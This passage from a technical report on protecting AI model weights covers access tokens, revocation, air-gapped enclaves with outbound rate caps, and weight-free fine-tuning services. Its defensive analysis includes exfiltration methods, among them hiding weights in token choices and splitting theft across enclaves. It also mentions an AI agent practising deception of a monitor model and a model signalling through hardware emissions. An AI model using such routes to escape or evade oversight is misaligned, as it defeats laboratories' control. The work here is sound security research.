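The fine-tuning service has to read the base model, which the researcher is not allowed to do. Giving the service standing permission to read every model would work, but it would expose the service to confused-deputy attacks. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a protocol that avoids this problem. The fine-tuning service sends the researcher's token to the token service, proves its own identity and receives a different token for the storage system. That token might allow it to read one base model and write one adapter. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

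The exchange can use impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the storage system receives only the researcher's name, as if she had read the weights herself. Under delegation, the token identifies both the researcher and the fine-tuning service, and the storage log shows that the service read the weights on her behalf. Delegation is better for weights because an investigator will want to know whether a person or a program opened the file. In either case, the laboratory should require the fine-tuning service to prove its identity. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

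An exchange also requires the token service to determine whether the new request is for less access than the old one. There is no standard way to compare two structured requests, because the meaning of a field depends on the system it controls. For example, permission to write includes permission to read in some systems but not in others.

Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, avoid the comparison by letting holders add conditions but never remove them. Suppose the researcher wants a script to question her finished model until four o'clock. The laboratory has given her a macaroon with the number *n* and the signature *s₀ = H(K, n)*. Here *K* is a secret key of the laboratory's, and *H* is a function that mixes a key and a text into a short number from which nobody can work back to the key. She then narrows it in two steps:

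1. She adds the condition *c₁*, "test questions only", and calculates *s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)*.
2. She adds the condition *c₂*, "before 16:00", and calculates *s₂ = H(s₁, c₂)*.

She gives the script *n*, *c₁*, *c₂* and *s₂*, but keeps *s₀* and *s₁*. The fine-tuning service has *K*, so it can repeat the calculation, compare the result with *s₂* and enforce both conditions. The script can add a third condition before passing the macaroon on. It cannot remove the time limit, because that would require *s₁*, which nobody can calculate from *s₂*. Holders can therefore attenuate a macaroon without contacting the token service, which would also suit AI agents that hand parts of a task to other agents.

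The drawback is that every service that checks macaroons needs *K*, and anyone who has *K* can make a macaroon with no conditions. A laboratory can reduce this risk by having one service do all the checking, which is less convenient, or by using newer designs based on public keys. A macaroon is also a bearer token unless one of its conditions names a key.

### Cancelling a token before it expires

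If the researcher reports her laptop missing, how quickly the laboratory can cancel her token depends on how the fine-tuning service checks it.

A self-contained token holds everything needed for the check. The fine-tuning service verifies the signature with the token service's public key, so it can check the token even when the token service is down. But because the fine-tuning service doesn't contact the token service, cancelling the token there has no effect, and the fine-tuning service will accept it until it expires at six. With central lookup, the token can be a random number, and the fine-tuning service looks up its permissions at the token service for each request. Cancellation then takes effect at the next request. But a program that sends ten requests a second causes 36,000 lookups an hour, and if the lookup service fails, the laboratory must either stop work or accept unchecked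 tokens.

Hugging Face used self-contained tokens that lasted 24 hours. Gu and colleagues found that a token kept working after the owner deleted the application it was for, and even after another user created an application with the same name. Someone who had obtained a token for a name in advance could enter the new owner's private application. To see whether attackers could guess names, the researchers compared Hugging Face with the code-sharing site GitHub. About 51 per cent of the organisations with Hugging Face applications had the same name on both sites, but only 4.9 per cent of those organisations' applications shared a name with one of their GitHub projects. The attack is therefore feasible against some organisations, but far from all. The researchers ran their attacks only on their own accounts, so this part of the study doesn't show that anyone has used the flaw.

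Hugging Face fixed several of the problems the researchers reported and paid them $2,369, but some flaws in its permission handling, including the exposed logs, were still open when they wrote. To avoid the naming problem, a token for model weights should identify the model by a fingerprint of the file or a number that the laboratory never reuses. "Version 3" is a safe identifier only if nobody can delete version 3 and upload something else under that name.

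A common compromise is to issue self-contained tokens that last about five minutes and to make the central check at every renewal. Cancellation then takes effect within five minutes at most, and the busy program in the earlier example causes 12 lookups an hour. Services can also keep a list of cancelled tokens and drop each entry when the token would have expired anyway, so short lifetimes keep the list short. Starting a training job and downloading an adapter are rare operations, and nobody can recall a downloaded adapter, so the laboratory may as well look up the token every time for these.

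Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the laboratory cancels the researcher's token at two o'clock, the fine-tuning service may still hold a valid token for the weights, and her job will keep running. The laboratory therefore has to record which tokens came from which and cancel them together. Macaroons are easier to cancel because every narrowed copy contains the original number *n*, so the laboratory can refuse them all by refusing *n*.

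### Credentials for programs

A program that fine-tunes a model every night can't touch a hardware key, so developers have usually given such programs a static API key, a long password that works until somebody cancels it. They often leave these keys where other people can read them. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub during 2024, a quarter more than the year before, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). The paper also cites earlier academic research in which many such secrets still worked long after they were published.

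Gu and colleagues found 3,418 different leaked credentials in the code and files of 4,846 AI applications. One belonged to Replicate's team, which had left it in an official application, and it also appeared in 76 others. Developers who followed the platforms' instructions for storing secrets could still leak them by printing them to a log. An automated scan flagged 936 applications for this, but a manual check of 500 of them confirmed only 94 leaks. If the rest are similar, the true number is about 180.

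With workload identity, a program doesn't need a stored password. The cloud or build system that runs the program signs a statement identifying it, for example as the nightly training job of the drug-interaction project. The program exchanges this statement for a short-lived access token. OpenAI (*Workload identity federation*) and Anthropic (*Workload Identity Federation*) both offer this exchange to customers, and OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* uses the protocol of Jones and colleagues. The *Tutorial* from Defakto, a company that supplies such identities, adds that OpenAI's access tokens never outlast the statement exchanged for them. If so, this limit is OpenAI's own choice, since the protocol leaves the decision to whoever implements it.

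These tokens are short-lived but not necessarily narrow. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* explains that the customer writes a rule tying an outside identity to a service account, and that the token can do whatever that account's roles allow. Each program can have its own account and audit trail, which is an improvement on a shared key. But if the customer writes a single rule that covers every program in the company and ties it to an account with every permission, the only improvement is that the credential expires sooner.

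### The value of a short lifetime

If a thief is equally likely to copy a credential at any point in its lifetime, he has on average half that lifetime to use it before it expires. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token, which is 2,160 times less.

This assumes that nobody notices the theft. If the owner always notices after *D* days and cancels the key, the thief's average access time falls to *D − D²/2L*. With a 90-day key and detection after ten days, the thief still gets about 9.4 days on average, more than 450 times the average for a one-hour token.

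It also assumes that the thief uses the credential immediately. Copies often sit in a log before anyone steals them, and then a short lifetime helps even more. Suppose a program logs each new token as it arrives, and a thief reads the log once a day. A one-hour token will still work in one case out of 24. A 24-hour token like Hugging Face's will always work, with 12 hours left on average. But a thief who copies everything on a machine will use whichever credential lasts longest, so a single forgotten 90-day key can cancel the gain from all the one-hour tokens.

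The gain can also disappear when programs renew their tokens automatically. Many OAuth systems do this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because they carry all the access granted to the program and aren't restricted to a particular service. A thief who copies an unprotected refresh token can keep collecting one-hour tokens. If the refresh token lasts 90 days, the thief gets 45 days of access on average, the same as with the old key.

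Tying the refresh token to a key in the laptop's security chip stops an attacker from using it elsewhere, but he can still use it on the laptop. If he controls the machine unnoticed for 45 days, he has access for all 45, because the laptop renews the token every hour and passes every check. Fett and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for code that an attacker injects into a web application. The code can use the signing key as the application does, and they think there is most likely no feasible defence except preventing the injection. The code can also sign statements dated in the future and send them away with the token, for use after the application has closed. A service can prevent this by requiring each statement to include a random value that the service has just chosen.

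Expiry still helps after the owner finds the intruder. Once she disconnects the laptop, any one-hour token he has taken stops working within the hour, while a copied static key works until somebody cancels it.

The laboratory can also require a person to take part each time access is renewed. The researcher's token can't be renewed, and she has to touch her hardware key to start a new session. An intruder who takes over her laptop at three o'clock can use the token until it expires at six, and must then wait for her to sign in again. When she does, he can alter the request before it leaves the laptop, so that she touches her key for one job and the token service issues a token for another. The policy service will approve anything its rules allow her to do, so in this attack those rules limit the damage far more than the expiry time does.

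### Five assumptions

All these mechanisms depend on the identity provider, the service that authenticates people and programs. Anyone who can register a new hardware key in the researcher's name can sign in as her, so an attacker who fools the help desk over the phone can get past even the strongest sign-in. With workload identity, the customer's own cloud or build system becomes part of the trusted computing base, because OpenAI and Anthropic accept the identities it signs, subject to rules the customer sets.

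The token service's signing key is more useful to a thief than any token. With a copy of the key, a thief can forge tokens for any person, model and period, and a service that checks only signatures will accept them. Expiry doesn't help, because the thief sets the expiry time. Central lookup helps somewhat, because the token service has no record of forged tokens. Keeping the key from the administrators who run the token service takes separate controls.

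Expiry also depends on the clock of the machine that checks the token. If that clock is an hour slow, a one-hour token works for two hours, and someone who can set the clock back can reuse expired tokens found in a log. Clocks always differ slightly, so services usually accept tokens for a short time after they expire. Five extra minutes hardly matter for a token that lasts an afternoon, but they double the life of a five-minute token.

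The system depends on the researcher's laptop to send the request she actually made. Checks on the laptop make tampering harder, but the fine-tuning service can check only that the signature is valid, not that she intended the request. For a dangerous permission, the laboratory can show the details on a second device and ask her to confirm them there, so that an intruder has to control both devices.

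Finally, the policy has to match what the laboratory intended. A rule that lets project members fine-tune a model may be sensible for a project of six people but reckless once two other teams have joined. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish, along with other public documents. They found that these documents describe the controls that enforce access in some detail but do not specify who writes the policy behind those controls. The developers may well have assigned people to write it without saying so. If they haven't, staff may review each rule change separately without anyone noticing how far the rules have drifted overall. The token service can't detect this drift either, because a token issued under an outdated rule passes every check.

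## Confining model weights to restricted systems

Reading the weights is the hardest operation to scope, because a thief needs to use the permission only once. Expiry times, spending limits and lists of revoked tokens restrict requests, and a thief who has copied the weights no longer needs to make any.

A laboratory can avoid giving people permission to read the weights by running operations on the weights for them, as the fine-tuning service does for the drug-interaction researcher. That service still has to read the weights, and so do the programs that answer prompts. An attacker who takes over one of these programs can read whatever it reads. The laboratory therefore has to control which software runs on the machines that host them and how much data can leave those machines.

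### Inside a weight enclave

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe a design for confining model weights to restricted systems in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for a non-profit task force that wants AI laboratories to have the option of reaching RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. They thank the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head of security at Anthropic, among others, for contributing, but note that this does not imply endorsement. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft that covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most ordinary controls to existing government standards. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the text on 4 June without changing the version number, according to a preview copy of its website.

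The design places weight enclaves inside a larger network, which the draft calls the SL5 Network. This network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It may join offices and data centres in different cities through encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. Each weight enclave must fit within a single facility, and enclaves at different sites may not connect to each other directly.

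Work that needs direct access to the weights happens inside an enclave. This includes training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model to get answers) and mechanistic interpretability (studying the model's internal computations). Less dangerous models stay outside the enclave. Research experiments that AI models design and run also happen outside it, on confined machines with limited privileges.

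Enclave machines run only software that the laboratory has approved. Engineers must test each program and sign it cryptographically before it goes in, and the AI chips check the signature again before running it. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding inside the enclave, meaning sessions in which the machine runs each command as soon as an engineer types it. Otherwise, an engineer, or anyone using her login, could write and run a two-line program that copies the weights without anyone reviewing it first.

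Even if every program is signed, an attacker may be able to misuse approved operations. A chip's work consists of many small operations, each harmless by itself. An attacker who controls the host machine that feeds operations to the chip could arrange them in an order that copies the weights out, much as the researcher combined permission to merge adapters with permission to download her results. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or that the laboratory could fuse operations into larger programs and check each program as a whole. They list the feasibility of both ideas as an open question.

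The enclave would hardly change how the drug-interaction researcher works. The training program is already signed, and her examples need no signature because they are data. If the examples come from outside, software must first screen them in a separate staging area for content meant to corrupt a model, and a person reviews whatever the software flags or cannot decide on. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. After training, she queries the model from her desk on the larger network, and only its answers leave the enclave.

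### Limiting how fast data can leave

Signed programs can still have flaws, and an attacker who exploits one may be able to run their own instructions inside the enclave. The design therefore adds an outbound cap, a hardware limit on how much data can leave the enclave per second. The cap works even if a thief encrypts the weights or disguises them as something else, because they still use as much bandwidth. Data can enter at full speed, so the cap doesn't slow the delivery of training examples.

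The time needed to steal a weights file is its size divided by the rate at which it can leave, *t = S / R*. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 terabytes. The table shows how long that file would take to leave at several rates, and how much ordinary text each rate would carry at four bytes per token.

| Outbound rate | Time for 1.05 terabytes to leave | Text the same rate can carry |
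|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | About 122 days | 25,000 tokens a second |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 12 days | 250,000 tokens a second |
| 4 megabytes a second | About 3 days | 1 million tokens a second |
| 1.25 gigabytes a second (a ten-gigabit connection) | 14 minutes | About 312 million tokens a second |

These rates are only illustrations. Thiergart and colleagues tell laboratories to choose their own rate based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect.

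Once outbound data is capped, the expiry of a credential matters again, even for reading weights. An attacker with a stolen one-hour credential that lets him read the model and send data out could copy the whole model four times over a ten-gigabit connection. With a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, he could take only 360 megabytes, or about 0.03 per cent of the model, before the credential expired. The cap also depends on expiry, because an attacker who can keep renewing his access could eventually copy the whole model.

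Stealing the weights could also take less than 122 days. A thief inside the enclave could round each parameter to half a byte before sending it, which would cut the time to 61 days but make the copy work somewhat less well. If the laboratory runs ten enclaves that hold the same model, an attacker who gets into all of them could take a different tenth from each and finish in 12 days, even without rounding. The laboratory should therefore set one cap for all the enclaves together and divide it among them.

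If legitimate answers already fill nine tenths of the connection, an attacker can use only the remaining tenth without disturbing anyone, and the theft would take more than three years. He could go faster by crowding out the answers, but then people would notice that the model had slowed down. Thiergart and colleagues also want laboratories to keep accounts of outbound data, look for messages hidden in ordinary traffic, and test the barrier by trying to get data out. They regard the cap as the limit that still holds if all of these measures fail.

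A cap on the network connection does not stop weights from leaving by other routes. Any transfer too large for the cap must travel on encrypted disks, and a terabyte disk fits in a pocket, so protection depends on the encryption, the physical guards, and the rule that two people must authorise the operation. A small radio transmitter can match a rate of 100 kilobytes a second, so the draft bans wireless devices from the secure rooms. It also requires shielded racks for the machines that process the most dangerous models, partly because an advanced model might be able to send signals by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its own hardware.

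### Services that send out more than the model's size

The cap works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption, which is reasonable for a few hundred researchers reading text answers but fails for a popular commercial service. A service that sends a million tokens a second at four bytes each sends 1.05 terabytes, the size of the model, in about three days. A cap high enough for its customers would also let a thief who had taken over the answering software send out slices of the weight file in place of answers.

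The draft avoids much of this problem because no part of the air-gapped network is open to the public. The designers expect the value of the most valuable models to come increasingly from automating research inside the laboratory. But AI agents that do research also write a lot of text. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, a cap of 100 kilobytes a second allows 500 agents, and a large laboratory could easily run more.

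When outputs are not small, Thiergart and colleagues say only that "alternative controls are required". They do suggest ways to keep outputs small, such as moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Interpretability research is a good candidate for this, because activations are far bulkier than text. If one layer of a model produces 8,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, a cap of 100 kilobytes a second would let out the activations for about six tokens a second. It makes more sense to run the analysis inside the enclave and send out a summary.

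The laboratory can also remove thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If they make up nine tenths of the text, removing them leaves room for ten times as many agents. Or the model inside the enclave can write a short plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside can turn it into code.

If a laboratory can't make the outputs small enough, it could have separate machines in the enclave check them by running the same model on the same prompt and calculating the probability of each token in the answer. The check would expose part of the weight file disguised as text because its tokens would have very low probabilities, while a real answer consists mostly of tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

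The laboratory need only check a random sample of answers. A thief would need about 260 million answers of 1,000 tokens each to send out 1.05 terabytes. If the checking machines examine one answer in 10,000 at random, they will check about 26,000 of his. On average, he will have sent only about 40 megabytes by the first check.

A careful thief would send plausible answers instead and hide the data in the choice between likely tokens. If the model typically has two equally likely tokens to choose from, each choice can hide one bit, compared with the 32 bits in four bytes of undisguised data. At a million tokens a second, the thief could smuggle out 125 kilobytes a second, and the whole model would take about 97 days. Checking the answers would give a busy service almost the same protection as a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, without slowing its customers.

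The laboratory could reduce the leak further by fixing in advance the random numbers that the model uses to choose its tokens. Each prompt would then have only one correct output, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

Checking answers takes extra processors. The machines that do the checking also become part of the trusted computing base, because an attacker who controls them can approve his own answers. Checking does not prevent distillation, because in that case the attacker wants the genuine answers.

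### Anthropic's ten controls

No laboratory has publicly claimed to run an enclave like this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), first published in February, lists ten controls that protect the weights of its more capable models. According to ai.rud.is, the August edition lists the same ten, and Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which. The table compares each control with the nearest requirement in the SL5 draft.

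| Control that Anthropic lists | Nearest requirement in Thiergart and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Limits on the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments | A hardware cap on each enclave |
| A second employee approves access to weights | Two people authorise operations on weights, one of them from the most strictly vetted group |
| Employees' devices run only approved software | Enclave machines and their chips run only approved, signed code |
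| Hardware security keys for signing in | Left to existing standards |
| Only approved company devices can sign in to systems that hold weights | Access only from secure rooms |
| Cloud rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Each enclave stays in one facility |
| Privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour | Left to existing standards |
| Separate networks for systems of different sensitivity | Physical and logical separation of enclaves |
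| Central monitoring that flags unusual activity | Accounts of outbound data and analysis of traffic |
| Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations | No outside connections at all |

The two lists look similar, but Anthropic claims less for its controls. It says its outbound limits make theft "more time-consuming and detectable", while the SL5 cap is meant to make theft impractical even if nobody detects it. Anthropic doesn't publish its outbound rate limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. It describes its approved-software rule as applying to employees' devices, so the rule keeps malware off laptops but doesn't govern what runs on the servers that hold the weights.

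Signing in again every hour protects the weights only if the outbound limit is also tight, as the four copies in an hour showed. Anthropic intends the network location rule, like a token tied to a key, to make stolen credentials useless on an attacker's own machines. Neither measure stops an attacker who works through an employee's computer.

Besides the state hackers and sophisticated insiders already mentioned, Anthropic's security claim excludes about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new attack chains. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request time-limited access. The claim therefore doesn't cover an employee who can request a session on such a system, even if she knows little about hacking. Session credentials exist for these employees,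 but an enclave would protect the weights against them better, because even someone with a valid session could not run her own code beside the weights.

There is some evidence that Anthropic keeps the use of its models separate from access to their weights. ai.rud.is reports that in April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key for several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody accessed the weights. The incident was a weak test of the ten controls because there is no sign that the contractors tried to get the weights.

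Anthropic expects attackers to try harder to steal model weights. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August report, the company argues that model capabilities are improving faster than defences. It also argues that stealing weights becomes comparatively more attractive each time it closes a legitimate way of extracting a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly or making distillation harder. If this is right, a laboratory that tightens its customers' permissions should tighten the protection of its weights at the same time.

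### What confinement costs

Confinement most hinders people who write new code for the largest models. An engineer testing a new training method normally runs it, looks at the result, changes a line and runs it again. Inside an enclave, every change needs testing and a new signature. If that took one working day, twenty attempts that normally fit into an afternoon would take four weeks.

The SL5 draft is designed to keep most of this work outside the restricted systems. On the larger network, engineers can run code that hasn't been through full human review, so they can develop a method on a smaller, less dangerous model and submit only the finished program for signing. This works as long as the smaller model behaves like the larger one. Interpretability researchers have a harder time, because they often want to study behaviour that only the largest model shows, and they may not know in advance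 what they are looking for. The laboratory could give them a signed tool that accepts a range of questions about the model's activations. A more flexible tool would be more useful to them, but it would also make it easier for an attacker to extract the weights.

The buildings also burden staff. The secure rooms have interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, with few exceptions, no windows, and two authorised people must be present at all times. In *Security*, a talk she gave ten months before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) said that moving leading engineers out to data centres in the desert would be extremely hard, since none of them wanted to go. The draft accordingly allows remote offices, in San Francisco for example, as long as they meet the same requirements. Thiergart also thought that the extreme compartmentalisation of information typical of American government programmes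 would reduce the industry's productivity too much.

The change would be large for laboratories that started from loose habits. In the same talk, Thiergart said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. She estimated most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, though she stressed that nobody publishes these ratings. She listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at level 5.

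Training one model at several sites would be even harder. At each training step, every processor calculates a gradient, a list of corrections with one entry per parameter, and the processors combine their lists before the next step. At one byte per correction, the uncompressed gradient for a model of 1.05 trillion parameters is at least as large as the model. Two enclaves limited to 100 kilobytes a second would need 122 days to exchange gradients once, and exchanging them daily would require about 120 times that rate.

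The sites would therefore have to send each other encrypted disks. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, with gradients sent between sites by disk once a day. They say that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules, or may need methods very different from today's. They would reconsider the rule if somebody showed that long-distance links could withstand a state attacker, but they are unsure whether even several encryption devices in a row would be enough. For now, a laboratory that followed the draft would have to fit almost any large training run into one facility.

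Commercial laboratories are spreading their models across more systems instead of confining them. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report says that weights are becoming harder to protect partly because of the growing number of machines at providers with uneven security. A laboratory could keep its best model in an enclave and sell access to weaker ones, but it would lose the income from selling the best one.

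To limit these drawbacks, the task force proposes that a laboratory build the rooms and order the chips in advance, keep working as usual, and switch to full confinement within six months if it judges the danger great enough. This spares researchers years of inconvenience, but it leaves the timing to the laboratory, which has a commercial reason to wait. Confinement also can't recover weights stolen before the switch.

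## Offering fine-tuning without releasing the weights

A managed fine-tuning service trains an adapter for a user on its own machines, so the user doesn't need a copy of the base weights. AI companies sell such services to customers, and a laboratory can offer one to its own staff, whether or not it keeps the weights in an enclave.

### What happens during a training job

In the simplest services, the customer uploads a file of examples, chooses a few settings and waits for the provider's program to finish. This suits people who want exactly the training method the provider wrote. Tinker, which the American AI company Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, gives the user more control. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* explains that the user writes a short program containing her data, training loop and loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from what she wants.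 This program runs on an ordinary computer, while the service does the heavy computation.

Suppose the drug-interaction researcher trains on her 2,000 corrected answers this way:

1. She asks for a new adapter on a named base model. The service creates the two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, for each weight matrix it will adjust, and keeps them.
2. She sends 20 examples with a request called `forward_backward`. The service runs the base model and the adapter on them and calculates how each number in *B* and *A* should change to reduce the loss. The base weights take part in this calculation but receive no corrections.
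3. She sends a request called `optim_step`, and the service applies the corrections to the adapter.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 a hundred times, she has used all her examples. She saves the adapter and asks the new model test questions.

A researcher can build most of the usual training methods from these few requests, because she decides what to send and how to score it.

The arrangement costs little to run because adapters are small. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. All users share the same unchanged base model, so the service can process examples from several users in one pass and apply each user's adapter to their own examples. This works only if an adapter is good enough for the task. Thinking Machines believes that adapters match full fine-tuning for many important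 uses, especially in reinforcement learning, and its Tinker service offers only adapter fine-tuning.

The researcher gets back answers, losses and token probabilities. The probabilities need a limit, because complete lists of them, covering every token in the vocabulary, reveal the model's last layer. If the interface reported the probability of any token she named, she could assemble those lists one number at a time. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,000 numbers, she would need about 400 million probabilities. A job like hers, with perhaps 200 tokens per answer, yields 400,000, so an ordinary quota would stop her long before she finished.

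Tinker is better evidence that the design is practical than that it is secure. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists models with 4 billion to a trillion parameters. Most of them come from developers who publish their weights, so attackers can download those weights without breaking into Tinker.

### Could a laboratory's own staff work this way?

*The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that most researchers who fine-tune models could do so without access to the weights. It guesses that 90 per cent of those at leading developers now use scripts on machines that can read the weights. A researcher with that access, or an AI agent doing the same job, can copy the weights, study the architecture, run the model without anyone logging its answers, and practise deceiving the model that the developer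 uses as a monitor.

If she can reach the model only through a service, she would have to break into the service's servers to do most of these things, and Redwood thinks those servers would be much easier to defend. The post sorts research by the access it needs. Research on reinforcement learning, new training tasks and a model's personality can be done through the existing interface. Engineers who make models run faster can usually work with early versions of a big model, and people who design the initial training mostly use small models. The main exception, as with enclaves, is interpretability. The author concludes that a majority of research, perhaps a vast majority, could be done without access to dangerous weights.

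The post discloses that Thinking Machines gave Redwood early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports. A year later, the company described Tinker as the same kind of interface that leading laboratories use internally. That is hard to reconcile with Redwood's 90 per cent figure, unless the laboratories run such interfaces on machines that also expose the weights. Neither Redwood nor Thinking Machines offers evidence.

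Researchers would reasonably object that an interface offers only the changes its designers foresaw, so someone who invents a new kind of layer can't test it by training an adapter. Redwood points out that the service could train all the weights instead. But then users could no longer share one base model, and every job would produce another full-size weight file for the lab to guard.

Debugging also becomes harder. A researcher who runs her own script can stop it and inspect any value in the model, while a Tinker user sees only what the service returns. Thinking Machines has improved its error messages and added a tool that shows how a job spends its time, which helps when a job crashes or runs slowly. But a user whose loss shoots up may want the activations, which reveal far more about the model than error messages or timings do. The laboratory therefore has to treat each new debugging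 feature as a permission to grant or withhold.

The objection about speed applies mainly to small experiments, for which the laboratory could let the researcher have the weights anyway. If a request takes 50 milliseconds to travel there and back, the two requests in each training step add a tenth of a second. That adds 2 per cent to a five-second step on a large model, but doubles a step that takes a tenth of a second on a small one. Redwood is unsure whether the interface is less efficient overall, since sharing the base model saves computation. Even if a tenth of researchers still needed the weights, the laboratory could concentrate its monitoring on them.

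### Permissions for jobs and adapters

A token for this kind of service can use the fields described earlier, but the service must enforce several permissions that ordinary sampling doesn't need. The table shows what the drug-interaction researcher might get.

| Permission | What she gets | What goes wrong without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | One version of one model | She can alter a model unrelated to her work |
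| Method | Supervised training of an adapter | Full training creates a second weight file, and reinforcement training runs extra code |
| Data source | The file of 2,000 answers | A thief can train on anything |
| Job size | One job, 100 steps, $300 | Costs grow, and so does the number of probabilities she can collect |
| Use of the result | Herself and two colleagues | The model may reveal its training data to others |
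| Export | None | Nobody can recall a downloaded adapter |
| Combination | None | A merged download reveals the base weights, and nobody has tested two adapters together |

Thinking Machines' *Data Model & Permissions* describes the permissions in Tinker. Each organisation divides its work into projects, which hold training runs and checkpoints (saved versions of an adapter). A Project Manager controls membership and can delete checkpoints. A Project Member can start training runs, and save and copy checkpoints. A Project Sampler can only find finished models and send them prompts. Samplers cannot train a finished model further, because that requires a different kind of checkpoint, which they cannot see. Only the person who opened a session can send it training steps. Thinking Machines intends this rule to stop teammates from accidentally disrupting a job, but it also stops them from adding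 their own examples to it.

These roles fail the composition test in one respect. Only a Manager can admit people to a project, but a Member can copy its checkpoints into any other project where they are a Member or Manager. Every organisation starts with a Default project in which everyone is a Member, so a Member can share an adapter with the whole company by copying it there. An administrator can prevent this by making the Default project read-only. By default, ordinary members can also create projects and invite others, so the administrator would have to restrict that too. The copy is independent of the original and survives its deletion. If the organisation has switched on backups, a Member can also restore a checkpoint that a Manager deleted.

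Thinking Machines presents copying as a convenience, and in a small company it probably is one. OpenAI is stricter and requires an administrator's key to share a tuned model with another project, according to OpenAI's *Checkpoints*.

Tinker's customers can also download their adapters. Thinking Machines' *API Reference* describes a signed web link that can have an expiry time. Such a link normally works for anyone who has it, so it should expire within minutes. Most of Tinker's base models are public, so a customer who downloads an adapter has a complete working model outside the company's control. Even if the base model is secret, the shapes of the adapter's matrices reveal the number and width of the layers it modifies.

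Customers who can't export an adapter depend on the provider to keep the base model running. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the models fine-tuned from it. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. New organisations lost access in May 2026, inactive ones followed in July, and the remaining customers will be unable to start jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice. Most leading developers were already keeping their best models out of fine-tuning services. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, listed Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only Google let customers fine-tune its flagship. Anthropic offered fine-tuning of an older, smaller model through Amazon.

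### When training runs the customer's code

In supervised fine-tuning, the examples contain the answers that the model should learn. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a program called a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For drug interactions, the function might look up each pair of drugs in a reference database and give one point for a correct warning.

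Reinforcement fine-tuning needs more permissions because someone has to run the customer's reward function. AWS's *Access and security for open-weight models* lists these permissions for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. The customer puts the function on Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small programs on demand. Besides the usual permission to start a job, she must grant permission to run the function. If the function uses another model to judge the answers, its own role needs permission to call models.

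AWS's example policies are broader than they need to be. The first specifies the reward function by name but allows any region and account. The second lets the function call every foundation model on the service, although it probably needs only one, as a judge. If a customer copies the second policy unchanged, anyone who can edit her reward function can use all those models at her expense.

In supervised training, a token that contains a data set's fingerprint largely fixes what the model will learn, because the answers are in the file. This protection is weaker in reinforcement training, where the file may contain only questions and the reward function determines which answers the model learns to give. Someone who can edit the function during a job can change what the model learns without changing the file or the token. Permission to edit reward code therefore amounts to permission to train,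 so the laboratory should record a fingerprint of the code and refuse changes while a job is running.

The laboratory must also decide where the reward code runs. On Tinker it runs on the user's computer, so Thinking Machines never has to run a customer's program beside the weights, but every answer has to leave the service. If the model writes eight answers to each of 2,000 questions and repeats this five times, the user receives 80,000 answers. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 320 megabytes, which would use up a weight enclave's outbound allowance of 100 kilobytes a second for 53 minutes. Running the reward code inside the enclave would avoid this traffic, but the laboratory would have to review and sign the researcher's program like any other that runs next to the weights.

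### What the training teaches

A valid credential shows that the researcher may train this model on this file, but not what the model will learn from it. The model's refusals can weaken even when every example in the file is harmless. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a small Llama model refused 74 per cent of 50 harmful requests before training on entirely harmless examples and 6 per cent afterwards. For a small Qwen model, the share fell from 100 to 22 per cent. The test counted refusals by looking for keywords, so it shows that the models refused less often, but not whether their answers were any good.

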